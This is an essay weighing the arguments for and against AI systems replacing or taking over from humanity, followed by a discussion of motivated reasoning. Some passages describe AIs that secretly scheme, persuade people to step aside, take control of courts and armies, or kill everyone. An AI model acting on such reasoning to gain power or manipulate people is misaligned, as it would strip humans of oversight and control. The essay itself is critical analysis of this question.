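A forecast can properly change which options people compare. If humans were certain to disappear, asking whether they should would be pointless, but what came after them would still matter a lot. Faggella reasons this way. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner reports that Faggella expects humanity to fade out not long after AI reaches human level, doubts that people will have much control over it, and hopes they can at least find "a nice way of bowing out". This is sensible advice for people who share his forecast, but for people who don't, it leaves out the option of humanity surviving.

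Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if humanity is too divided to stop succession, people who object to it can't refuse it.

Shapiro denies that replacement is even likely. He thinks that people care too much about their own survival to pay for it, so "No AI God will get investors." He is unconvinced by the objection that people might compromise a little each year until machines ran everything. But that would only require each investor to pay for an AI that does one more job more cheaply, which investors already do. More convincingly, Shapiro suggests that people with access to superintelligence might use it to become healthier and more beautiful humans. There is no obvious reason to think this less likely than their abandoning the human form.

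### What makes a stage "next"?

Sutton encourages people to take "the point of view of the universe" and feel positive about succession. He describes four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Humans, animals and plants reproduce by copying, but AIs could design other AIs, which would design others in turn. He thinks people should be proud to have started this. Torres quotes a similar phrase from Vox, which says successionists see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution".

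Shapiro finds a related sequence in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Insects and trees mostly have to wait for evolution to change them (Life 1.0). Humans can change what they know but have limited power over their bodies (Life 2.0). Machines could redesign both their software and their hardware (Life 3.0).

These sequences may describe a real increase in flexibility, but they don't show that the later stages are better. Biological evolution isn't progress towards a goal. It has produced cave fish without eyes and tapeworms without guts, because their ancestors reproduced well enough without them. The later stages of the universe needn't be better either, since physicists expect them to be dark, cold and empty.

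Sutton is open to change partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is far from perfect. Patel replies that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before joining it.

### The worthy successor and the flame

Faggella tries to describe the right kind of change with his idea of a worthy successor. Sutner quotes him as defining such a successor as having greater capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other traits, which needs an argument. Outsmarting and outliving his enemies doesn't make a general a better man or make his life worth more than theirs.

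An account of one of his symposiums, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, defines a worthy successor differently, as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". This definition avoids deriving worth from power, but it makes the thesis nearly empty, because anyone who would gladly prefer an AI to be in charge has a reason to put it in charge. The dispute is about what an AI would have to be like before anyone should prefer it.

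In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, if they were clearly many distinct individuals and not a hive mind, and if they had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that an AI with almost any goal would develop some of these traits, since even one whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines. Other traits might not develop this way, so an AI's skill at physics is poor evidence that it would care about music.

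Faggella bases his own account on a metaphor in which life is a flame and each species is a torch that carries it for a while. What matters, in his view, is that the flame keeps burning and spreads. He uses Spinoza's word *potentia* for what the flame carries, meaning roughly the whole range of powers by which living things persist and develop. Humans have more of it than sea snails, and he thinks a posthuman intelligence could have unimaginably more. He has talked of one that could populate galaxies or perhaps escape into other dimensions.

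Someone who cares about potentia has a reason to want such beings to exist, but it doesn't follow that humans should make way for them, because creating them doesn't by itself end humanity. To justify replacing humans, Faggella would also need to show that there isn't room for both, or that humans would get in the way.

Shapiro thinks Faggella must show that humanity is inferior, unworthy of preservation and irredeemable, and accuses him of misanthropy. Faggella doesn't need to show that much. A teacher can believe that a pupil will surpass her without thinking herself worthless. But Shapiro is right that "superior" doesn't imply "must take over the cosmos", since being better at something doesn't entitle anyone to take it over from others.

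### Verdon's thermodynamic argument

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, appeals to physics for a similar conclusion. He draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England about how matter organises itself when something supplies it with energy, as the sun does on Earth. The basic result compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running exactly backwards. If the process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, then

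P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. When *Q* is ten times *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo, and England suggests that matter can drift in this way towards structures that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. Living things are very good at it.

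Verdon extends this to civilisations, arguing that those that capture more energy grow and spread, and that intelligence helps them find more. He infers that people should go along with this tendency, which he has called the "will of the universe", by building more powerful AI as fast as possible.

The equation describes which changes are hard to reverse. We can't infer from it that matter always finds the structure that releases the most heat, let alone that such structures are good. Energy-hungry civilisations don't need our encouragement if the universe really does favour them, and if they do need it, we are entitled to ask what we would gain by giving it.

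Heat is also a poor measure of what a civilisation achieves. A kilowatt-hour ends up as the same amount of heat whether it runs a hospital or a heater in an empty room. Verdon can reply that he wants civilisations to turn energy into something useful, but he can't use thermodynamics to determine what is useful.

### When one quantity stands for everything good

Critics of successionism make a general objection to arguments of this kind. People notice that everything they value has some property, such as complexity, and conclude that this property is what they value. The critics ask what a universe would be like if it had as much of the property as possible:

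| Quantity | What has the most of it |
|---|---|
| Complexity, in Kolmogorov's sense | Random noise |
| Entropy | Gas that has spread out evenly |
| Negentropy, or distance from maximum entropy | A motionless universe at absolute zero |

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million sevens. A program that prints a million letters of *Middlemarch* has to be much longer, though it can still exploit patterns in English. A million random letters have no patterns, so the program has to contain practically the whole text. If we judged a text's value by its Kolmogorov complexity, the random letters would be worth more than the passage from *Middlemarch*.

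The critics expect that intelligence would do no better, and think it seems safer only because nobody can define it mathematically. But there are mathematical definitions, such as the one Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It measures an agent's intelligence by the reward the agent would earn across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. This definition supports the critics' point, because an agent with the highest possible score could fill the universe with machinery and never enjoy any of it.

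The objection is very damaging to anyone who identifies value with a quantity from physics or computer science, but less damaging to successionism as a whole, because more familiar values have the same problem when maximised. Maximising pleasure would lead to the permanent ecstasy that Sparrow described. People who want a human future can still treat pleasure as one good among several, and a successionist can say the same about complexity.

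Someone can also favour succession without wanting to maximise anything. One commenter imagines a person fifty years from now who knows a compassionate, intelligent and poetic AI, and who would rather have it as a descendant than have biological children. That preference rests on ordinary feelings about character. The commenter asks why anyone who expects to feel this way later, without having been tricked or become addicted, shouldn't accept the view now. One answer is that nobody can yet tell whether they will have been tricked. Another is that a person who chooses an AI as a descendant leaves other people free to have children, while replacing humanity would not.

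### The forestier forest

The same critics have a parable about a man who wants to replace forests. He offers to build a woman walking in a wood a much "forestier" one out of plastic plants and drones. She says she likes real plants. When he asks why, she mentions their smell, their variety, the insects that live in them and the sound of wind in the leaves. He promises more of each, and accuses her of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

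The walker can't list everything she likes about the forest, and whatever she leaves out may disappear. Love and happiness are harder to describe than forests, so an AI that maximised somebody's description of them could lose even more. People who become addicted to fentanyl keep choosing it, and this is no reason to start taking it. So it wouldn't be enough for the man to say that the walker would keep choosing his forest once she had tried it, and that this would prove she preferred it.

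Some readers think the man is right, or would be if he had designed a better forest. A forest of plastic plants would obviously be worse than a real one. One commenter describes a better one, with trees the size of redwoods and gardens 200 feet up, growing in the soil that collects on the branches. It would have peaches, walnuts and glowing mushrooms, wolves that never attacked people, and no mosquitoes. The commenter adds that today's American forests are far from their original state. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwood forest, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, so preserving forests exactly as they are would also preserve a lot of damage.

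This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that what we have can't be improved. Most walkers might want to visit that forest, and they would be right to. But they would be judging it by human preferences, such as enjoying climbing trees and disliking mosquito bites. If AI replaced humanity, the people whose standards made the new world seem better would no longer be there to enjoy it or object to it. Humans also mind being replaced, which trees presumably don't. Even the commenter wouldn't replace every forest, because variety is valuable, so the reply supports adding AIs to the world more than it supports removing people.

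Another commenter objects that potentia doesn't belong on the list of quantities. The commenter reads Faggella as asking what kind of process should shape the future, and takes potentia to mean the growth of richer forms of life in a way that respects human individuality. The commenter, who doesn't claim to speak for Faggella, also says that the worthy successor idea casts doubt on whether humans must be in charge without assuming that AIs will take their place. This reading is more cautious than Faggella himself, whose interview series is about "what's after man" and how to create a worthy successor.

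If potentia isn't a quantity, it has no absurd maximum. But then it is much harder to establish that an AI has more of it than all of humanity, as Faggella's definition of a worthy successor seems to require. People can agree without numbers that *Hamlet* is better than a limerick, but they would want more than that kind of judgement before doing something they could never undo. And if potentia includes respect for human individuality, an AI that let humanity fade out would not be a worthy successor.

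## Reasons for keeping a human future

Successionists claim that AI successors would be happier, kinder or more capable than people. Someone can believe this and still want humans to keep the world. They may simply prefer humans, think that nobody has the right to end humanity, or doubt that anyone knows enough to do something so permanent.

### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, compares her attachment to humanity with her attachment to her family. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and wouldn't kill or sterilise them to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She doesn't claim that her family is objectively worth more than anyone else's, and would find it odd to tell other people to prefer it to their own. She likewise admits that a theory of objective value that required "biological meat-humans" would be hard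 to justify. She wants her own kind to continue, and objects that successionists deny people this preference altogether.

Philosophers use the word *partiality* for giving extra weight to one's own family, community or kind. Barnett suspects that many people who oppose AI successors simply favour the human species. Panickssery openly favours it and sees nothing wrong with doing so.

She would accept humanity changing through very gradual improvement, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept descendants who had evolved inside a computer, if the simulation were accurate and every generation in it lived a full life, because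 she values her children for themselves and not as a step towards someone better.

One reader asked what Panickssery means by her "kind". It can't be DNA if simulated descendants would qualify. Her examples suggest an unbroken line in which each generation approves of what comes next, but approval often comes only afterwards. Another reader said his younger self had fought for months against changes he now fully endorses, and would have been horrified by the person he became. If that can happen within one life, it will surely happen over centuries. Panickssery's condition may therefore rule out much ordinary human history. If she relaxes it, it may allow descendants as strange as any AI, and her disagreement with successionists would be mostly about how those descendants came to exist.

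She also says that biology has hardwired her preference for humans. A reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that an urge isn't acceptable just because it is natural. But he suppresses his urge because it harms people, so we need to know whether preferring humans harms anyone.

### Would the same reasoning excuse racism?

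A white supremacist also says that he prefers his own kind. If Panickssery's preference needs no further justification, it is hard to see why the white supremacist's does.

One answer is that, unlike a racist's preference for his own race, a preference for a human future can be satisfied without harming anyone. Parents may spend their savings on their own child's education, but they may not bribe an examiner to fail somebody else's. A racist who wants a country for his own race has to expel people who already live there or deny them rights. Panickssery can have a human future if nobody builds the successors, and AIs that never exist lose nothing. Only someone who accepts Shiller's disputed duty to create happier beings has to reject this answer.

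The answer is weaker once conscious AIs exist. If a million of them wanted to make others like themselves, and humans forbade it only because they prefer a world of humans, that would look much more like racism. Partiality is therefore a better reason not to create successors than to mistreat AIs that already exist. By Panickssery's reasoning, those AIs would also be entitled to favor their own kind.

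The comparison with a family is also weak. People favour their relatives partly because they have lived with them, cared for them and made promises to them. Nobody has done this with eight billion strangers, so in this respect a species is more like a race than a family. Panickssery could reply that humans share feelings, bodies and a long history. These connections are real, but some are matters of degree, and an AI that had grown up among people might share part of that history.

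Suppose an AI developer has spent ten years on an AI, loves it like a daughter and cares more about it than about most people. If Panickssery may prefer humans without justifying it, the developer may prefer his AI. But that preference wouldn't entitle him to let the AI displace other people, just as favouring a child doesn't entitle a parent to evict the neighbours.

This limit also applies to Panickssery. She can't forbid the developer to keep his AI merely because she prefers humans. She would have to show that it endangers other people. People who are partial to different things can't use their partiality to settle what they should do together, so they need a fair way to decide.

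### Who would have to consent?

One of Kulveit's counter-arguments in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is what he calls "basic legitimacy". He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, neither of which makes it right.

Surveys suggest that he is right about what most people want. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. A company that went ahead anyway would be overruling people on a matter that affects all of them. Majorities can be wrong, though, so this opposition doesn't prove that succession would be bad.

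Shiller's proposal rules out force, so a small minority who kept having children could keep humanity going. Suppose 99% of people have no children, and the remaining 1%, or 80 million people, have three per couple. If their descendants do the same, each generation is one and a half times the size of the last, and after twelve generations there are about 10 billion people. His policy would therefore probably lead to a world with both humans and AIs.

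A handover could happen with much less agreement. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving digital minds political and economic rights. The author, a utilitarian blogger who wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, expects these minds to become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. Nobody would have to seize power, and the change would extend the liberal tradition of giving rights to beings whose interests count.

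But people can agree that an AI may vote without agreeing that its owner may copy it. In a country with 100 million human voters, a company that ran 150 million copies of one AI could win every election. People who wanted to treat existing AIs fairly would need to limit how many more anyone could make.

Bentham's Bulldog replies to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that nearly all future minds may be digital, in which case keeping all power with humans would exclude far more beings than a handover would. This reply is strong if those minds will exist anyway, but it gives no reason to create them, because declining to create a mind doesn't disenfranchise anyone.

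The essay also compares handover to familiar limits on democracy, each of which leaves people a protection that they could lose if they handed everything to AI. Voters let representatives decide for them but can remove those representatives. Children can't vote until they grow up. Nobody asks the public which cancer treatments to develop, but patients can refuse a treatment even if they know nothing about cancer.

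Even unanimous consent might not be enough for Kulveit. He warns against confusing an AI's power to persuade with progress in moral philosophy, since some people have already given resources to personas of the chatbot GPT-4o and campaigned for its rights. If a much more persuasive AI convinced everyone to step aside, their agreement would be poor evidence that stepping aside was wise. Some of an AI's arguments will be good, so people shouldn't ignore them all, but they should check them with help from someone other than the AI that would benefit.

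Kulveit also says that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for all potential future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. Neither claim is very convincing. If the interests of people who might never exist count, so do those of AIs who might never exist, and there could be far more of them. Many of our ancestors struggled for a particular king or church, and we don't think we must preserve either for their sake. The claims of people alive now who want grandchildren are much easier to defend.

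### Destroying what nobody understands yet

Kulveit's best argument is that nobody fully understands consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity could permanently destroy something important that people hadn't noticed. He thinks much of what is good about humans may be too subtle to put into an explicit argument.

Defenders of almost any old institution can say that its value is too subtle to explain, and some of those institutions were terrible. But people who abolish a monarchy can restore it if they miss it. Human extinction cannot be reversed, so an unexplained doubt deserves more weight here than in ordinary politics.

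Kulveit adds that humans could become much wiser, individually and together. A wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover, and he would regard that very differently from one that competition forced on people now. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then acting as if they had established the much bolder claim that whatever succession is likely to happen will be good. Someone can accept the modest claim and still favor waiting.

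Readers criticized this from both sides. One, who hopes for a union of humans and AI, thinks it is unrealistic to count on human wisdom because AI is improving much faster than people. He points out that people founded the United Nations in 1945 and still fight wars. Another thinks Kulveit concedes too much, since most people wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle even if humanity were already as wise as it could be.

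The first reader may be right about how slowly people improve. But even if nobody became wiser, people would learn a lot about whether to give AIs more power by spending a century watching how they behaved with a little. The other reader's complaint is fair, because an argument for waiting can't justify refusing forever. Anyone who would refuse in all circumstances needs to appeal to something like Panickssery's partiality.

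### What waiting could cost

Waiting leaves humans in charge, and humans make serious moral mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog observes that past societies routinely oppressed people, tortured prisoners and fought needless wars, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get morality right. Ignoring the suffering of wild animals may be one such mistake, and mistreating digital minds on a cosmic scale would be a worse one. People who stayed in power could make such errors permanent, so keeping humans in control also risks irreversible loss.

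Advice from AIs might not be enough to prevent this. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it, and they would probably ignore an AI that told them to take wild animals seriously. So the essay recommends handing most important decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their minds for good reasons. Its guess is that a sensible compromise between moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that muddling along under human control would achieve less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best possible.

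These figures depend on the assumption that the best future consists mainly of filling space with extremely happy minds, or something else that most people wouldn't choose. Someone who thinks a future is good if free people live well and treat others decently will not believe that such a future misses 99% of what matters.

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand over power today, and would first want strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, as well as stable preferences and great skill at philosophy. The AIs would also have to do well at less important jobs, such as running a company, before anyone trusted them with more. Meeting these conditions would already mean waiting, so the disagreement with Kulveit is largely about how long to wait and who decides when the wait is over.

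Suppose that people are 90% sure their AIs are good enough, that another 50 years of testing would make them 99% sure, and that either a mistaken handover or a permanent human error would ruin the future. If there is a 5% chance that people make such an error during the 50 years, waiting gives about a 94% chance of a good future (0.95 × 0.99), which is better than 90%. If the chance of error is 20%, waiting gives only 79%. Waiting is better as long as the chance of error is below about 9%. A permanent error within 50 years seems unlikely unless people have technology powerful enough to enforce it, which superintelligence might provide.

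The essay suggests a legal process, like a constitutional convention, by which humans could take back power if the handover proved to be a mistake. This would be very valuable if it worked. But AIs that controlled the courts and the army would have to cooperate with it, and people would most want to use it if the AIs had turned out worse than expected.

The essay also argues against a human veto by comparing it to letting an amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which wouldn't make him play better. But Carlsen has proved his skill by winning thousands of games, and everybody agrees on what counts as winning, whereas people disagree about what would make the future good and have no list of correct answers to test an AI against. Bentham's Bulldog expects the right answers to look "bizarre and alien", which makes testing even harder, because a badly broken AI would also give bizarre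 answers. Requiring AIs from several companies to agree would help, but companies train their AIs on much of the same human writing, so the AIs could all make the same mistake.

### Dividing up the universe

People who want a human future and people who want as much happiness as possible might both get most of what they want. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs used the rest of the cosmos for whatever turned out to be best. A reader of Panickssery's argument proposed a more generous split that would give people with ordinary values everything within a billion light years and leave the rest to people with grand cosmic ambitions.

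A total utilitarian would give up even less by leaving humanity the solar system than by leaving Shiller's small human communities on Earth, since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars. Panickssery would keep her family and their descendants.

But distance doesn't settle every moral disagreement. Another reader pointed out that filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't compensate for filling another with factory farms. Someone who thinks digital minds are suffering in a distant galaxy won't stop caring because it is outside their territory. The AIs might likewise object to how humans treated animals on Earth. Humans would also be relying on the AIs to keep the bargain for as long as the AIs are stronger, which would be forever.

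### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres, who objected to the word "successionism", sorts these disagreements by distinguishing *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the state of affairs afterwards. Almost everyone thinks that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether there would be anything bad about being extinct.

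On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about, so if everybody freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, art or knowledge that would never exist. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held such a view, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". *Pro-extinctionists* think that being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them forbid killing anyone to bring that about.

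Torres accepts, with some qualifications, an equivalence view, which gives strong grounds for opposing an AI that kills eight billion people. Torres adds that the last generation might suffer a special despair, since they couldn't comfort one another by saying that it's not the end of the world. But on this view there is little wrong with Shiller's plan, as long as the last people are content. Torres, a fierce critic of AI companies, may therefore have fewer objections to a peaceful end to humanity than Panickssery, who would object even to a gentle takeover by llamas.

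Kulveit's point about force and trickery is also an objection to a way of going extinct, so it wouldn't apply if humanity were ended by fair means. His point about values that nobody understands is an objection to being extinct, and applies even if everyone consents.

Further-loss views don't necessarily favour humans either. If the loss is happiness or scientific knowledge, AIs might make up for it, as Barnett argues. Some philosophers also define humanity in ways that could include AIs. Torres notes that Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as "human" if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. By Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill every person on Earth without causing human extinction, so people who agree that humanity must survive may still disagree about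 whether biological humans must.

### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people think human extinction is especially bad. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The first difference is four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who thought the second was greater must have been counting something besides deaths. The researchers described these participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

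Each participant saw one of five versions. Besides the basic version, there was one about zebras and one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Another reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future. In the "utopia" version, humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, with these results among people who gave the expected ranking:

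| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

The American result for the sterility version wasn't clearly different from the result for the basic version, but the other increases were statistically significant in both countries. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the basic and utopia versions, the figures were 37% and 77%. The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

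Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. This fits the large effect of a short reminder. But the test is very demanding, so the basic figures don't mean that three-quarters of people see nothing bad about humanity being extinct. With a world population of 8 billion, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 1.6 billion. To find extinction uniquely bad, a person would have to count the end of humanity as worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who counted it as equal to 4 billion would still say that the step to 80% was worse.

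The experiments also don't show what people would think of human extinction if AIs carried on afterwards. Participants in the utopia version were told that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, but AI successors might preserve both, and might also have the happy future that participants were so reluctant to lose. A better test of successionism would add an outcome in which all humans die but happy, conscious AIs keep human culture going, and check whether people think this is much better than an empty world.

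Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked participants more directly whether human extinction within 100 years would be good or bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Each sample was small, with 143 to 251 people. On average, participants considered extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering, which is hard to reconcile with a pure equivalence view.

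The reasons that the American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations. AIs that continued human science would at least partly address the worry about progress, but they wouldn't reassure someone who felt a duty to future humans. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask about AI successors, so we can't tell how many people would still object.

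They also found that people's concern for human survival depends on how you ask. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. So Kulveit can fairly say that most people don't want humanity to end, but he can't assume they would give up much to prevent it.

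*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by the consulting firm Bryson Gillette, comes closer to the subject of succession by AI. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly every mental task. Asked about possible reasons not to develop it, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% called potential extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

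Replacement and handover got almost the same score, although most people would presumably consider extinction far worse than losing control. Participants rated each reason separately, so someone could call both very good reasons while dreading one much more. The 23% who called possible extinction a bad reason may have thought it too unlikely to worry about, so they didn't necessarily welcome it.

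## What it means to call an argument motivated

Panickssery says openly that she prefers her own kind. Most people who write about ethics don't say what they would like to be true, so their opponents often make claims about it. They usually say "you only think that because" and then cite something unflattering about the writer's job, feelings or friends. This is sometimes a good reason to trust an argument less, but it can also be irrelevant to the argument.

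Psychologists call reasoning *motivated* when a person's wish to reach a conclusion steers their reasoning towards it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential review, distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. A person can have both, as when a patient reading about her illness wants to know the truth and also wants it to be that she will recover.

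A motivated reasoner sincerely believes his conclusion, unlike a barrister who defends a client she believes guilty. In Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they believe what they want to believe only if they succeed. They search their memories for helpful facts, and don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted a different answer. A student who hopes to do well at university will recall the exams he passed, but if he failed nearly all of them, he may have to accept that he won't do well.

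### Five things the charge can mean

Suppose that Ruth writes an essay arguing that it is morally fine to eat beef, and a critic calls her argument motivated. He could mean any of the following:

1. Ruth owns a cattle ranch and will lose money if people stop eating beef.
2. She has eaten beef all her life and finds it comforting to think she did nothing wrong, or she enjoys seeing herself as the defender of an old way of life.
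3. She lives in a ranching town where people admire those who stand up for beef and avoid those who don't.
4. She believes that only humans have rights, and her argument uses this belief as a premise.
5. She is repeating a catchy line, such as that people have canine teeth and so must be meant to eat meat, which spreads because it is easy to remember.

Ruth might want money, comfort or the approval of her neighbours, and any of these desires could bias her reasoning. But the critic needs to show more than a motive, because Ruth may have bought the ranch after she had already concluded that eating beef was fine. People choose their jobs and friends partly based on what they believe, so we would expect ranchers to approve of eating beef even if none of them had ever reasoned badly about it.

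Comfort is an especially easy motive to allege. If Ruth had concluded that eating beef was wrong, the critic could have said that she enjoyed feeling purer than her neighbours. Since he could have alleged a motive of this kind whichever way she argued, it doesn't explain why she argued as she did.

The critic also can't infer much about Ruth from her town. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out that conservatives are on average more sceptical of climate policies than liberals, but some conservatives strongly support them. Political identity would be a bad guide to how those conservatives reason about the climate.

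The same review suggests that identity may matter more than money. A coffee drinker might resist news that coffee is unhealthy more because drinking coffee is part of his identity than because he would miss the taste. If so, a fourth-generation rancher could be more biased than an investor with the same sum at stake. Hutmacher and colleagues think this needs more research, since people show similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to their identity.

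Ruth's belief that only humans have rights is different because she states it openly in her essay. A critic who rejects it should explain what is wrong with it, since revealing that she holds it adds nothing.

People can repeat the catchy line about teeth without having a motive. Ruth, for example, might dislike beef and repeat the line just because she has heard it so often. The critic has noticed a fact about which arguments she hears. If people pass on arguments because they are short and funny, then hearing one many times is no evidence that it is good or bad.

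### Bulverism and the bank balance

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Validity depends only on the premises and the conclusion, not on who wrote the argument. The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a claim only because of where the belief in it came from.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name *Bulverism* to the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be so foolish, without first refuting them. He named it after an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody again.

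A motivated argument can still be correct. Bulver's mother may have been right about her husband's motives, and perhaps he only brought up triangles because he liked correcting people, but it is still true that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.

Lewis also imagined a man who thinks he has a lot of money in the bank. This might be wishful thinking, but we can find out only by checking his accounts, not by studying his psychology. If the sums turn out to be wrong, his wishes may then help to explain the mistake.

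This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But if the man is asking for a loan and won't show the lender his accounts, the lender has only his word to go on and would be foolish to ignore how much he wants the money.

### How a debunking argument works

A *debunking argument* tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause does not track the truth. It has roughly this form:

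1. Someone holds belief B because of process P.
2. P would have led them to B whether or not B was true.
3. So P gives them no justification for B.

Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, and someone who reads it believes the room is at 20 degrees. Once she learns that the thermometer is stuck, she should stop relying on it. But she hasn't learned that the room is at some other temperature, and it may well be at 20 degrees. If a second, working thermometer also reads 20, her original belief is justified after all.

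So to show that B is altogether unjustified, one must also show that the person has no other good reason for B, and showing that B is false takes even more. People who make debunking arguments often skip both steps.

People also sometimes treat any cause of a belief as a reason to doubt it. *You just believe that because*, by the philosopher Roger White (2010), begins with his belief that his friend Tom has a new baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory causes his belief, but it is also a good reason for it. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so when they were small. This doesn't undermine the belief, because teachers say it as a result of what astronomers have discovered.

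One of White's examples is a much clearer case of debunking. A man wakes up in hospital convinced that Smith murdered Jones, then learns that this belief is a strange effect of his coma. He now has no reason to think that Smith is guilty, or even that anyone murdered Jones.

White separates this from cases in which learning the cause of a belief only prompts someone to look at it again. A woman might realize that she supports the death penalty only because she was brought up to, then look into the evidence and find it weaker than she had supposed. She should then change her mind because the evidence is weak, not because of how she was brought up.

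### When everyone has been influenced by something

The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who studied philosophy at Oxford in his day mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while people who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen had gone to Oxford and accepted the distinction. He thought he had good arguments for it, but he would probably have found the opposing arguments convincing if he had gone to Harvard.

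Almost everyone could tell a story like this about some of their beliefs. According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016), some philosophers worry that many of our beliefs are unjustified because such influences are everywhere, while others think that influences this common can't be much of a problem. Anyone who uses them to argue against nearly every belief also casts doubt on their own.

Vavova argues that people should become less confident to the extent that what they learn gives them good reason to think they are mistaken. This fits Cohen's case. Oxford and Harvard disagreed, so one of them had taught most of its students a mistake, and he had learned at Oxford the arguments that made him think it was Harvard. Another answer, that he has to become less confident only if he has reason to think he fell short of his own standards of reasoning, seems too lenient, because careful students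 at both universities could have said they met theirs.

The same approach helps with Ruth. Things other than evidence influence everyone, so we learn very little from finding out that they have influenced her. It is more informative to learn that she has a strong financial interest, because people with such interests are wrong more often than others.

### What debunking can undermine

Suppose that Ruth's essay contains the following argument:

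1. The cattle on Ruth's ranch have good lives and die painlessly.
2. They would never have lived if nobody ate beef.
3. It is permissible to kill an animal painlessly for food if it has had a good life that it would not otherwise have had.
4. So it is permissible to kill Ruth's cattle for food.

The argument is valid, and a vegan can check that as easily as a rancher can. Its validity doesn't depend on any fact about Ruth. Her motives are relevant only where the reader has to take her word for something.

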